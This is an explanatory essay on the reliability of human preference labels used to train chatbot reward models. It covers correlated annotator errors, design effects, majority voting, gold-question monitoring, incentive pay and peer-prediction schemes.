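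These interviews show that it happens but not how often. Surveys give some numbers, though for written answers rather than preference labels. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. Of those 44, 14 had seen suspiciously similar answers from different workers. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted to using AI for open-ended questions. Researchers who worry about AI use were probably more likely to take the survey, but respondents may also have missed many cases. An annotator who asks a chatbot to choose between A and B would be even harder to catch, because the label contains no writing to examine.

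Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) showed in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that AI suggestions can make people's labels much more alike. They recruited 410 annotators to tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each quote, and some of them saw tags suggested by GPT-4, an older model.

| Share of GPT-4's suggested tags that annotators applied | Without seeing them | After seeing them |
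|---|---|---|
| At least three of five annotators | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions changed the majority's labels as well as how often annotators agreed. The majority applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 19 of the 200 quotes with suggestions, up from four without them. Annotators took 66 to 79 seconds per quote with suggestions and 54 without, so they weren't simply rushing, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. They also passed questions that tested their understanding about as often with suggestions as without. A company that relied on speed and these questions to check quality would have missed the change.

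The researchers showed these people the suggestions. An annotator who asks a chatbot in order to avoid reading presumably follows its advice more often. But choosing themes for a quote is more open-ended than comparing two answers, and annotators might resist bad advice when one answer is plainly wrong.

Using different chatbots would only partly solve the problem. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's tags matched those of Llama, another company's model, better than they matched the unaided majority's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten AI judges on preference pairs and found that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't eliminate their shared errors.

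AI help can still improve labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people with AI tools reached higher agreement than people without them (87% compared with 81% in one test, and 77% compared with 76% in another). The advantage was clearest on objective tasks, and the paper notes that few annotators are experts in every kind of maths and code. If a tool runs the code and shows that it fails, annotators should agree, because the evidence is about the response itself. Agreement is less reassuring on matters of opinion, such as when the tool picks the better of two poems.

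### How early labels affect later comparisons

Labels can also affect the responses that annotators compare later. The InstructGPT paper describes a cycle of collecting comparisons of the current best model's outputs, training a new reward model on them, and using that to train the next model. Most of the comparisons came from models that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the effect was probably limited. Llama 2's 14 weekly batches gave early labels more opportunity to influence later ones.

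Suppose half of a chatbot's responses are concise, half are long, and both kinds are equally good. First-week annotators favour length, so the reward model wrongly adds 1 to the scores of long responses. With a penalty of τ = 0.5 for moving away from the starting model, training multiplies the odds of a long response by e², or 7.4, which raises the share of long responses to 88%. If the company compares two responses at random, the share of pairs with one long and one concise response falls from 50% to 21%. A second round with the same error would reduce that share to about 3.5%.

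The company can't treat the second week's labels as a fresh check on the first week's, because second-week annotators see few of the comparisons that would reveal the first week's mistake. This is true even if they judge every pair they see with care and their labels are independent given those pairs.

### What dependence costs in information

A labelling pipeline picks a few vendors and then collects many labels from each. This breaks the standard assumption, which Liu, Wang and colleagues describe, that each label is drawn at random from a whole population. Survey statisticians have long had the same problem when they sample households from a few villages, and they measure the resulting loss of precision with the design effect.

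Suppose that n labels in a group each have variance s², and that any two have a correlation of ρ beyond what the items explain. This ρ is the intraclass correlation. The variance of their sum contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of ρs², one for each ordered pair of labels. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With independent labels, the variance would be s²/n. The design effect is the part in square brackets:

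design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would estimate the average equally well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case in which 1,000 annotators, in groups of 200, each supply one label. If ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the effective sample size is about 48.

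**Nobody has directly measured ρ for preference annotators**, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. They chose 0.1 as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| ρ (groups of 200) | Design effect | What 1,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.2 | 834 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 334 |
| 0.05 | 11.0 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 40.8 | 25 |

A correlation of 0.01 between any two people's labels would be very hard to notice, but it would still remove two-thirds of the company's information.

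Adding labels to the same groups barely increases the effective sample size. At ρ = 0.1, a group can never be worth more than 1/ρ = 10 independent labels. If the company in the example doubled each of its five groups to 400 labels, its effective sample size would rise from 48 to 49. Adding the same 1,000 labels as five new groups of 200 would raise it to 96.

The same arithmetic applies when each person labels thousands of pairs. Suppose 20 annotators label 5,000 pairs each, roughly the scale of the Skywork project. If labels from the same person have a correlation of only 0.01, the 100,000 labels provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones.

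The loss also depends on what the company wants to know. If annotators' taste for long answers varies by vendor, ρ may be high when the company measures whether people prefer length but close to zero when it measures whether they prefer accuracy, provided that long answers aren't more or less accurate than short ones. A single effective sample size for a whole dataset would therefore be misleading.

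Researchers have measured these correlations for AI judges. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had an average error correlation of 0.206, so they were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 on another task, which made its nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. These figures don't measure how correlated human annotators' errors are, but they become more relevant as more annotators ask AI models for advice.

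### Lost precision and bias

Dependence makes an estimate less precise, whereas bias moves it in one direction. This distinction is central to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis that people who work under sustained distress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They also propose that people under the same conditions may change in the same way.

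Labellers could carry over psychological strain from other work if they also screen violent or abusive material. Comparing responses could also cause strain when prompts concern self-harm, abuse or a crisis. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and there is much less about people who compare chatbot responses.

Their illustration follows the effect through training. Suppose annotators are under strain for 20% of labels, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. Across all labels, the probability of choosing it rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. On a pair that would otherwise split evenly, 53% of labels now favour comfort. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the comforting response an extra

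ln(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12

Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the comforting response by exp(0.12/τ). If τ = 1, the odds rise by 13%. If τ = 0.1, they rise by a factor of 3.3, so a model that would otherwise have given the comforting response half the time gives it 77% of the time. These figures assume that training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and the penalty. Real training may produce a larger or smaller change.

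The shift of 0.03, or three percentage points, is the same whether or not annotators are independent, but dependence makes it harder to detect. With 1,000 independent labels, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the shift is nearly two standard errors. If the 1,000 labels are dependent and carry only as much information as 48 independent ones, the standard error is 7.2 points and the shift is less than half a standard error, too small to distinguish from noise.

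This is a hypothesis, and the 20% and 15 points are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect preferences to change with exposure to distressing content, and the resulting style to appear mostly in answers about distress or loss. They say the hypothesis would lose support if chatbots became equally warm on every subject, because deliberate training for a friendly tone would then be a better explanation. It would also lose support if labels stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions.

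### Why a large majority can still be wrong

Companies sometimes collect several labels for the same pair of responses and take the majority. Suppose annotators choose the better one 75% of the time when they are careful. The company sends each batch to everyone at once, and a fifth of the batches arrive just before a deadline, when all the annotators guess. Overall, each annotator is right 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70% of the time.

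Compare them with annotators who are also right 70% of the time but whose errors are independent:

| Votes per pair | Majority right, independent annotators | Majority right, annotators who all guess together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 86.1% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 89.7% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

With more votes, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on careful batches but remains no better than a coin flip on deadline batches. It is therefore right at most 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90% of the time. With five votes per pair, the two workforces look almost the same, so a small pilot study could easily miss the difference.

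The correlation between any two annotators' errors is only about 0.05 in this example. Using the design effect, an unlimited number of annotators would be equivalent to about 21 independent ones, whose majority vote would be right 97% of the time. The true maximum accuracy is lower because the shared errors all fall on the same batches. Effective sample size describes the precision of an average and can understate how much correlated errors harm majority votes.

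A shared chatbot can further lower the highest accuracy a majority vote can reach, even while it makes individual annotators more accurate. Suppose the annotators are always careful and right 75% of the time, but 40% of them start copying a chatbot that is right on 80% of pairs. Average accuracy rises to 77%. But on the pairs where the chatbot is wrong, only 0.6 × 75% = 45% of annotators choose the better response, so a majority vote among many annotators is almost always wrong. The highest accuracy the vote can reach therefore falls from nearly 100% to 80%. The same drop occurs whenever more than a third of these annotators copy the chatbot.

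In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine AI judges on a panel were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A company that relied only on disagreement to find errors would have accepted all 51 wrong answers because the judges were unanimous.

The same problem can arise when each pair has just one label, if annotators' lapses are concentrated on one kind of pair. For example, if every annotator guesses on long legal questions, collecting more labels on those questions won't teach the model which answers are better.

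### Statistics that assume independence

The standard fit, as Liu, Shi and Sun write it, weights all labels equally, even if 200 of them came from one vendor. The usual measures of uncertainty are therefore too small when labels are dependent.

Suppose a company has five vendors each label 200 pairs chosen at random from the same pool. Their annotators choose the longer response 36%, 47%, 57%, 62% and 78% of the time, an average of 56%. If the company treats the 1,000 labels as independent, it gets a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 59% and concludes that people prefer longer responses. If it treats each vendor as one independent observation, the interval runs from 36% to 76%, and the data no longer show whether people prefer longer or shorter responses.

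Poor labelling can lower or raise agreement scores. If annotators all guess before a deadline, agreement falls, and the company can at least notice the drop. But agreement rises if they all take the same shortcut. Two annotators who independently choose the better response 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of pairs, while two who always pick the longer response agree on every pair. Very high agreement, such as the κ of 0.98 among students who labelled tweets within a minute of each other, may reflect shared circumstances more than careful work.

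In the InstructGPT project, the screened labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so higher agreement didn't mean that the labellers had passed a stricter selection.

Methods that infer accuracy from agreement can rate less accurate annotators above more accurate ones. The standard Dawid–Skene method, for example, estimates annotators' accuracy from how often they agree, and assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose Ann and Carl copy the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, while Beth works alone and is right 80% of the time. Ann and Carl always agree with each other, but Beth agrees with each of them on only 62% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3).

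If errors were independent, Ann and Carl could agree on every pair only if both were always right. Beth would then have to be right 62% of the time to match them on 62% of pairs. A method that assumes independence will therefore rate the two copiers as perfect and Beth, the best annotator, as poor. Jointly estimating each annotator's β has the same weakness, as does basing payments on comparison with peers.

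Knowing every annotator's true accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem of dependent labels. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three AI annotators in which a method that assumes independence has the correct accuracy figures but still infers the wrong label, because it counts votes from two closely related annotators as separate evidence. *CARE* (2026) derives how large the error can be when such methods ignore a common influence on the judges. The error grows as that influence becomes stronger relative to the effect of real quality.

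Shared AI advice can also inflate the test scores of the AI that gave it. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's tags against the majority's tags, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against annotators who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against those who had.

### Group-aware statistics and separate vendors

A company can get more accurate confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of labels. The usual bootstrap draws individual labels at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. A group bootstrap instead draws vendors or annotators and includes all the labels from each one drawn. In the example with five vendors, resampling labels gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while resampling vendors gives 6.3. The 6.3 figure is still a little low, since the usual formula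 for five groups gives 7.1. The method works better with dozens of groups.

Resampling annotators accounts for personal habits but not for a deadline that affected a whole vendor. Resampling vendors accounts for both, but a company may have only two or three vendors, which is too few for any formula to give a reliable estimate of how much vendors vary.

If a company splits its labels at random, the same annotators and prompts appear in the training and test data, so a reward model can score higher by learning one person's taste. The InstructGPT researchers kept customers whose prompts were in the training data out of the test data. They also divided labellers into five groups and tested reward models on labellers excluded from training. Accuracy was nearly three percentage points lower for these labellers than for those included in training. To find habits shared across a whole vendor, a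 company would have to test on labels from another vendor.

Group effects in the reward model can absorb some of these habits during training. For instance, the company could give each vendor g its own taste for length, u_g:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + u_g × (length of A − length of B))

If one vendor favours long answers much more than the others do, u_g accounts for the difference and keeps it out of the reward scores. But the company has to suspect length first. And if all the vendors favour length equally, there is no difference to detect, so the preference ends up in the scores.

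*JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels from people and AI models, allows for two explanations when judges agree, that the current label is correct and that the judges share a persistent bias. It updates both as new judgements arrive. Under this approach, agreement from a tenth annotator at the same vendor should raise the company's confidence in a label less than agreement from an annotator at a different vendor.

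Spreading the work over more vendors reduces dependence. With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 labels from five groups of 200 provide as much information as 48 independent labels, while 1,000 from 50 groups of 20 provide as much as 345. This works only if the groups are separate, but vendors may recruit the same freelancers, pass on the same instructions from the client and employ people who consult the same chatbot.

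Scheduling may be easier to change. In the majority-vote example, annotators all guessed on the same batches because they received them at the same time. If the company staggered the batches so that each annotator's deadlines fell on different pairs, a large group's majority vote would almost certainly be right, even if nobody worked harder. Staggering conflicts with the Setswana sentiment study's advice to finish each batch within a short window, but a short window also exposes annotators to the same temporary problems.

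Many companies already have the data to estimate ρ. In the five-vendor example, chance alone would give the vendors' percentages a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The actual figure is about 16, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.1 for the preference for length. The calculation requires random assignment of pairs to vendors and a record of who labelled each pair. Outside researchers can seldom do it because the available datasets don't reliably identify the annotators, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, and often lack detailed records of who received which tasks.

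## Monitoring annotators and paying for effort

A company that records who labelled each pair can also check how carefully each person works. It can have an expert label some of the same pairs, plant gold questions with known answers, or show an annotator the same pair twice. Liu and colleagues put expert review and repeated pairs on one scale. An annotator with attention rate η passes a single check with probability

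(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how much a check reveals. If c is 0, careful annotators and guessers both pass half the time, and the check is useless. If c is 1, a fully careful annotator always passes. Gold questions fit the same formula.

### How many checks it takes

For expert review, c is the average over all pairs of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½), where p is the chance that a careful annotator chooses response A and p_e is the chance that the expert does. If each chooses A 75% of the time, c is 0.25, and it rises to 0.81 if each chooses A 95% of the time.

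For repeated pairs, c is 1 − δ, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator gives a different answer the second time. If careful annotators repeat 95% of their choices, c is 0.9. For gold questions, c is 0.96 if careful annotators get 98% right.

Suppose an annotator's attention rate falls from 95% to 80%, and the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the fall. The number of checks it needs is roughly

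n = [(1.645√(a₁(1 − a₁)) + 0.842√(a₀(1 − a₀))) / (a₁ − a₀)]²

where a₁ and a₀ are the pass rates before and after the fall. The last column below gives the number for a larger fall, to 50%.

| Check | c | Pass rate at η = 0.95 | Pass rate at η = 0.80 | Checks to detect a fall to 80% | Checks to detect a fall to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, 75–25 pairs | 0.25 | 61.9% | 60.0% | 4,200 | 470 |
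| Expert review, 95–5 pairs | 0.81 | 88.5% | 82.4% | 195 | 30 |
| Repeated pairs, careful people repeat 68% | 0.36 | 67.1% | 64.4% | 1,900 | 215 |
| Repeated pairs, careful people repeat 95% | 0.90 | 92.8% | 86.0% | 115 | 20 |
| Gold questions, careful people get 98% right | 0.96 | 95.6% | 88.4% | 75 | 15 |

Expert review of close pairs is very expensive. Assessing one annotator would take an expert 490 hours, at seven minutes for each of 4,200 comparisons. Using the majority view of a large panel as the reference would raise c to 0.5 and cut the number of comparisons to about 880, but several experts would then have to label every pair.

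Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with real data. They calculated the lowest error rate that any test could achieve, even one that knew the true preference probabilities. On three of four public datasets, reducing this error to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 labels. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear favourite. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly review would cover a few hundred of them. If experts had to review that many, the company might as well hire them to do the labelling, though it would still have to check their work.

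Expert review can also punish careful work. Suppose an expert prefers blunt answers 75% of the time and an annotator honestly prefers gentle ones 70% of the time. They agree on 40% of pairs when the annotator reads carefully and on 50% when the annotator guesses, so the annotator could score higher by guessing. Other annotators may learn what the expert likes and label to match. An advantage of expert review is that the expert can randomly pick which labels to check after the annotator has finished, so nobody knows in advance which ones to be careful about.

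**Repeated pairs** avoid the problem of differences in taste because annotators are compared with themselves. Liu and colleagues show that this works better than expert review when 1 − δ is larger than the expert's c, which is likely if people have stable tastes that differ from one another. But if a 75–25 split arises because each person's choices vary, a careful annotator will repeat their choice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), so c is 0.25, the same as for expert review.

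In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 68% of their choices, which suggests that people waver quite a lot. If all the participants were fully careful, c was 0.36 overall and only 0.17 when they had called one response "slightly" better. Self-consistency may therefore lose much of its advantage on close pairs, where expert review is weakest.

The formula may also understate how quickly consistency falls. It assumes that an annotator who sees a pair twice is careful either both times or neither time. If their attention lapses independently on the two occasions, agreement depends on η², and about 50 repeats would be enough instead of 115.

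Annotators can game this check by remembering their answers or by following a rule. Swapping the positions of the two responses catches someone who always picks the left response, but not someone who always picks the longer one.

Gold questions need the fewest checks, but only if they have clear answers and annotators can't recognise them, the two criteria in Liu and colleagues' separate paper on golden questions. They use a reward model to predict which response people will prefer in each pair, and keep the pairs with the most certain predictions. Human experts can then remove any bad ones. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's predictions matched the human label for over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs.

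The researchers recommend a few tens to about 100 gold questions, since annotators can exploit a small set. For example, those who compare notes will notice which questions keep coming up.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some gold questions were ordinary-looking pairs chosen by the reward model, while others contained an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. The researchers compared people who got every gold question right with people who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in accuracy on the remaining pairs when the gold questions looked ordinary. This is good evidence that realistic questions better identify careful annotators, but weaker evidence that they make anyone more careful, which is how the researchers partly interpret it.

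Requiring a perfect score would be too strict with a larger set of gold questions, because an annotator who gets 98% of such questions right on average has only a 36% chance of getting 50 in a row right.

Gold questions are easy, so they also miss some kinds of poor work. An annotator with half the normal precision still chooses correctly 88% of the time at a reward gap of 4. If the reward model that picks the questions favours long answers, the longer response will win in many of the "certain" pairs. The company therefore needs to add some pairs where the longer response is clearly wrong.

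### Why timing matters

A screening test can't detect a decline in labelling quality that starts after hiring. OpenAI used such a test to help choose labellers for InstructGPT. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the soft cut-off was 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels.

An average over the whole campaign can also hide a decline. Suppose an annotator answers 20 gold questions a week for ten weeks, with an attention rate of 95% for the first six weeks and 50% for the last four. They get about 96% of the questions right at first and 74% later, for an average of 87%. If the pass mark is 85%, the company will accept all their work, including four weeks in which they guessed on half the pairs. This can happen in practice, as nine CIFAR-10H workers declined sharply but still passed that dataset's attention checks.

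A running chart would catch it. One simple version, which statisticians call a cumulative sum chart, keeps a score for each annotator:

1. Start at 0.
2. Add 7 for each wrong answer to a gold question.
3. Subtract 1 for each right answer, but never go below 0.
4. Investigate if the score reaches 15.

The weights reflect how much each answer reveals. A wrong answer is about six times as likely from the half-attentive annotator as from the careful one, while a right answer is only slightly less likely. Three wrong answers raise the alarm if there are no more than six right ones between them.

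With these rules, an annotator whose attention falls to 50% would trigger an alarm after about 14 gold questions on average, or less than a week. At 80% attention, the alarm would take about 54 questions, or nearly three weeks. An annotator who stayed at 95% would trigger a false alarm about once every 550 questions.

A careful annotator will rarely trigger a false alarm, but among 100 such annotators each answering 20 gold questions a week, three or four would do so every week. An alarm should therefore lead to more checks or a conversation with the annotator, not to dismissal.

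The company also has to spread the gold questions through the week, since 20 questions on Monday morning won't show how annotators work on Friday afternoon. Even then, it will miss short lapses, because if 2% of items are gold questions, a lapse of 20 items usually contains none. As with anchor pairs, the questions have to stay equally hard.

### Pay that depends on checks

Monitoring shows the company which annotators are being careful. The company can give annotators a reason to be careful by tying their pay to the results. It announces a pay rule, the annotator chooses η, and the company then checks n labels and pays according to the rule.

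Liu and colleagues compare this with an ideal case in which the company can see η directly. The company would pay just enough to cover the annotator's effort and whatever they would gain by turning the job down. It would choose the η that maximizes the value of the data minus this wage.

In practice the company sees only n pass-or-fail results, so luck affects what the annotator earns. Most people dislike risky pay, so the company must either pay more on average to compensate them or accept less effort. The shortfall is how much worse off this leaves the company than in the ideal case.

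Under linear pay, each check counts equally:

pay = base + slope × share of checks passed

The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/(I × n), where I is the Fisher information from one check:

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

Liu and colleagues prove that no pay rule can make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate. Under a two-level bonus, which pays annotators a fixed extra sum if they pass enough checks, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(I × n × log n).

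If the company increases the number of checks from 100 to 400, the shortfall falls to 25% of its original level under linear pay, but only to about 44% under the two-level bonus. To cut the shortfall to a tenth of its original level, the company would need 1,000 checks with linear pay and about 5,400 with the bonus.

The bonus does worse because annotators adjust their effort in response to it. More checks make it easier to tell a careful annotator from a careless one, so a careful annotator becomes almost certain to get the bonus and can relax a little. They reduce their effort until reducing it further would lower their expected pay too much. This leaves them fairly close to the pass mark, where luck still affects whether they get the bonus.

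For example, suppose c is 0.9 and the company pays a bonus to anyone who passes at least 15 of 20 checks. A fully careful annotator gets the bonus more than 99.9% of the time, and one who guesses on everything gets it 2% of the time. The test separates these two well, but it often misses annotators who guess on only some of the pairs. Someone who guesses on a tenth of them still gets the bonus 99% of the time, and someone who guesses on three-tenths gets it 85% of the time.

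The bonus would work much better if effort were all or nothing. Liu and colleagues cite Frick and colleagues (2023), who found that the shortfall from a two-level bonus shrinks exponentially when people can choose only among a few separate effort levels. The company then only has to tell careful work from guessing, because annotators can't be slightly less careful. Liu and colleagues argue that annotators can be careful on any share of pairs, so the shortfall shrinks at the slower rate. That seems right for most labelling, although an annotator who decides each day whether to read properly or use a chatbot is closer to the all-or-nothing case.

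Linear pay also has practical limits. If annotators care only about their average pay, linear pay reaches the ideal with any number of checks, as long as the slope is 2/c times the cost of extra care. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that careful reading takes $1.25 worth of effort per label, or $1,250 for 1,000 labels. If c is 0.9, the slope must be about $2,780. At $31 an hour, 1,000 seven-minute labels pay about $3,600, so over 70% of an annotator's earnings would depend on the checks. With only 20 checks, luck alone would typically move their pay by about $160.

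With expert review of close pairs, where c is 0.25, the slope would be $10,000. To keep average pay at $3,600, the base would have to be about −$2,600, so annotators would owe the company money before the first check. Better monitoring therefore makes incentive pay cheaper for the company and more tolerable for the annotators who depend on it.

In simulations based on real preference datasets, Liu and colleagues found that repeated pairs generally gave a smaller shortfall than expert review, especially on the ambiguous PKU data. However, their main simulations assumed that a careful annotator changes only 1% of answers. The people in the three-day retest changed 32%, so repeated pairs probably have a smaller advantage in real labelling work.

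The theory also doesn't directly cover effort that declines over time. Linear pay has another advantage here, because the last check is worth as much as the first. With a single bonus at the end of a campaign, an annotator who has passed enough checks has no financial reason to keep reading, and neither does one who can no longer reach the pass mark. Weekly bonuses would reduce this problem, but each payment would be based on fewer checks.

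Paying annotators for accuracy costs more when an AI assists them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers people who correct an AI's output and earn more when the final answer is right. As the AI's error rate p falls, checking changes the result less often, so the pay needed to sustain any given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. A drop from 10% to 1%, for example, raises the required pay about tenfold. A company that shows annotators an AI's suggested choice could have the same problem. It could respond by planting some wrong suggestions and paying annotators for catching them.

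### Paying annotators for agreeing with one another

When a company has no correct answers to check labels against, it can pay annotators according to how their labels relate to other people's. Economists call this peer prediction. Paying for simple agreement is risky because annotators with unusual opinions earn more by hiding them.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment for comparisons that uses three annotators and three responses. The first compares A with B, the second compares C with B, and the third compares C with A. Write each label as +1 if the annotator chose the first response named and −1 otherwise. The first annotator earns

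s₁s₂ − s₁s₃

which rewards agreement with the second annotator and penalises agreement with the third. Someone who prefers A to B has learned that A is probably good and B probably bad. They should therefore expect C to do better against B than against A, and honest reporting gives them the highest expected pay.

If all annotators pick the first response named without reading the responses, every label is +1 and each annotator earns 1 − 1 = 0. Random guessing also earns 0 on average. The method needs only one comparison from each person, but the pairs have to fit together in groups of three, which can require up to six times as many comparisons.

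If all annotators choose the longer response, their choices follow a perfectly consistent ranking, even if length has nothing to do with quality. The payment is 2 when C is between A and B in length and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.67. Careful annotators are less consistent and earn only about 0.37 on average if reward gaps have a standard deviation of 2 and β is 1. Choosing the longer response therefore pays nearly twice as much as careful work and takes almost no effort.

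This is consistent with the proof that honesty pays best. The proof compares honest reporting with strategies that start from the annotator's own judgement of the pair, such as reversing or ignoring it. It doesn't cover a rule based on some other feature that everyone can see.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer payment scheme with the same weakness. Annotators rank several responses, earning a point for each pair they order the same way as a peer and losing a point for each pair they order differently. If the peers are honest, honesty gives an annotator the best chance of reaching any given level of pay, so the incentive also works for people who dislike risk or need a minimum score to keep their job. The scheme also allows for annotators who differ in precision. In tests on simulated rankings and a dataset of sushi preferences,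 payments tracked the quality of people's reports better than the alternatives did, but nobody was working for the payments.

The researchers acknowledge that annotators could earn as much by all submitting the same fixed ranking. Their solution is to shuffle and rephrase the responses for each annotator, so that people can't coordinate on "first" or "second". Annotators could still coordinate on length, however, because the longer response usually remains longer after rephrasing.

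With single pairs and the same assumptions as before, careful annotators would earn 0.39 points per pair, while annotators who all choose by length would earn the maximum of 1. Once more than about 28% of peers choose by length, an annotator earns more by doing the same than by reading, even before counting the effort saved.

Peer payment would also reward annotators who copy the same chatbot. A company could pair responses of equal length, but it can't remove every shared cue. A better defence is to use gold questions on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, because they bring in evidence from outside the group.

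Some peer payments also create unnecessary competition. In one simulation in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), 50 workers each do 50 tasks, and the bonus threshold is the 75th percentile of everyone's scores. About three-quarters of the workers would miss such a bonus even if they all worked carefully.

Another proposal from 2025, *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, sets out three properties that a good payment system should have. They concern equilibria in which people answer without information, the incentive to report honestly, and the incentive to make an effort. The researchers propose a method, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three. Until they do, it is a research plan that a company could not rely on.

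### Changing the work itself

Better incentives won't help much if annotators are exhausted or the responses are too hard to compare. Changing the work itself may help more, though few researchers have measured how such changes affect preference labels.

A paid ten-minute **break** in every two hours leaves 110 minutes for labelling, so each label costs the company about 9% more. For pairs with a reward gap of 1, the break is worth the extra cost if it raises the attention rate from 80% to about 83%. It is not known whether a break would do this. Trainee radiologists partly recovered after midday breaks, but in the three-hour laboratory experiment described earlier, breaks restored people's energy more than their motivation.

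**Shorter sessions** should help for the same reason, if fatigue is the cause. They won't help if annotators are making less effort because they have learned that the company rarely checks. Annotators may also earn less per hour, since they have to reread instructions and settle in more often. Paying for that time would be fairer, and a company could randomly assign session lengths to find out whether the extra cost is worthwhile.

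The case for **narrower batch windows** is the weakest, because the students in the Setswana tweet study may have agreed more only because they conferred. A short window also makes it harder for annotators to stop when they are tired. A company that wants annotators to understand the instructions the same way can hold a practice session and then let them label separately.

**Splitting responses into claims** has the best direct evidence, from the experiment with DxHF, the tool built by Shi and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3% with the tool. Because both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, it takes about twice as many ordinary labels to provide the same evidence about which response is better. The tool added 18 seconds per comparison, which cost about 16 cents at $31 an hour, so it should pay for itself whenever an ordinary comparison takes longer than 18 seconds.

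The gain was 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out answers given with complete certainty. Some participants found the tool distracting on simple comparisons, which suggests making it optional, as DxHF does with a button. The average gain is only moderately certain (p = 0.03). Each participant made only ten comparisons, so the study can't show whether the tool slows a decline over weeks.

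Shi and colleagues also warn that the tool is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. Because GPT-4 extracts the claims, any mistake it makes could mislead every annotator who sees that pair.

**Routing by recent accuracy** means sending work elsewhere when a person's performance drops. Mou and colleagues built a system that either labels an item itself or passes it to a person. It learns how the person's accuracy usually changes over a session and receives feedback on whether the person's recent answers were right, whereas an ordinary system of this kind assumes that the person is always equally reliable.

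The researchers tested it with simulated people whose accuracy followed the records of three CIFAR-10H workers. The combined accuracy of person and machine was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points higher than with the ordinary system. When the researchers replayed the workers' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers. On simulated moderation of hate speech, the gains were 0.9 to 1.4 points. In a simulation of chest X-ray reading, a score for separating healthy from abnormal cases rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers had deliberately exaggerated the radiologists' decline.

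Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern, not from tracking recent accuracy. Removing feedback on recent accuracy reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 points in the main image test. This feedback mattered more when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, contributing up to 0.58 points. A company might therefore get much of the benefit by learning when quality usually falls and scheduling easier work for those hours.

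Applying the method to preference labels would be harder. It requires checking whether recent answers were right. For preferences, that means using gold questions or repeated pairs, and a few dozen of those give only a rough estimate. The system would also need a more reliable labeller to send the work to. If that labeller is an AI model, the company trains on the AI's preferences when it has the least human evidence to check them against. Sending the pair to a rested annotator avoids this.

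A simpler option is to keep everyone's assignments the same and change how much their labels count. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, multiply each labeller's weight after every round by 1 − α × (their average squared error), where α controls how quickly weights change. Labellers report honestly because they want influence over the model. That motive may fit activists or expert advisers, but probably not most people who label for an hourly wage. The company also needs to learn later which response customers preferred.

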